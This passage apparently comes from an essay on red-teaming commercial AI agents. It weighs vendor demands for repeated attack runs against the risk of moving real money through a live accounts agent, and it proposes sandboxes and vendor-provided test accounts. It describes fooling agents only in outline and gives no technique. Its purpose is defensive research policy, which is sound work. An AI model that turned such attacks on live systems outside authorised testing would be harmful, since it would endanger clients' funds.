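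These conditions work badly for flaws that appear only some of the time. One successful run proves that an agent can be fooled, and a cautious tester would stop there. But a vendor that requires evidence of a 50% attack success rate needs many runs, each of which could move real money if the test uses a live accounts agent. Researchers can reduce this conflict by measuring the rate in a sandbox and asking the vendor's permission for a single live test to confirm the flaw.

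Vendors could remove most of it by offering test accounts inside the real product, with invented clients and no connection to a bank. *Defusing Explosive Prompts* tested commercial services through accounts its researchers set up themselves, but a vendor can isolate such accounts much better than a customer can. Some vendors already help in smaller ways. Of the nine that Piao and colleagues rated most supportive, five publish guides to testing their AI, and the travel company Skyscanner supplies an example query. A legal AI company could offer an invented law firm for testing. The researcher who found the exposed files at Filevine had been looking for a demonstration version of the product.
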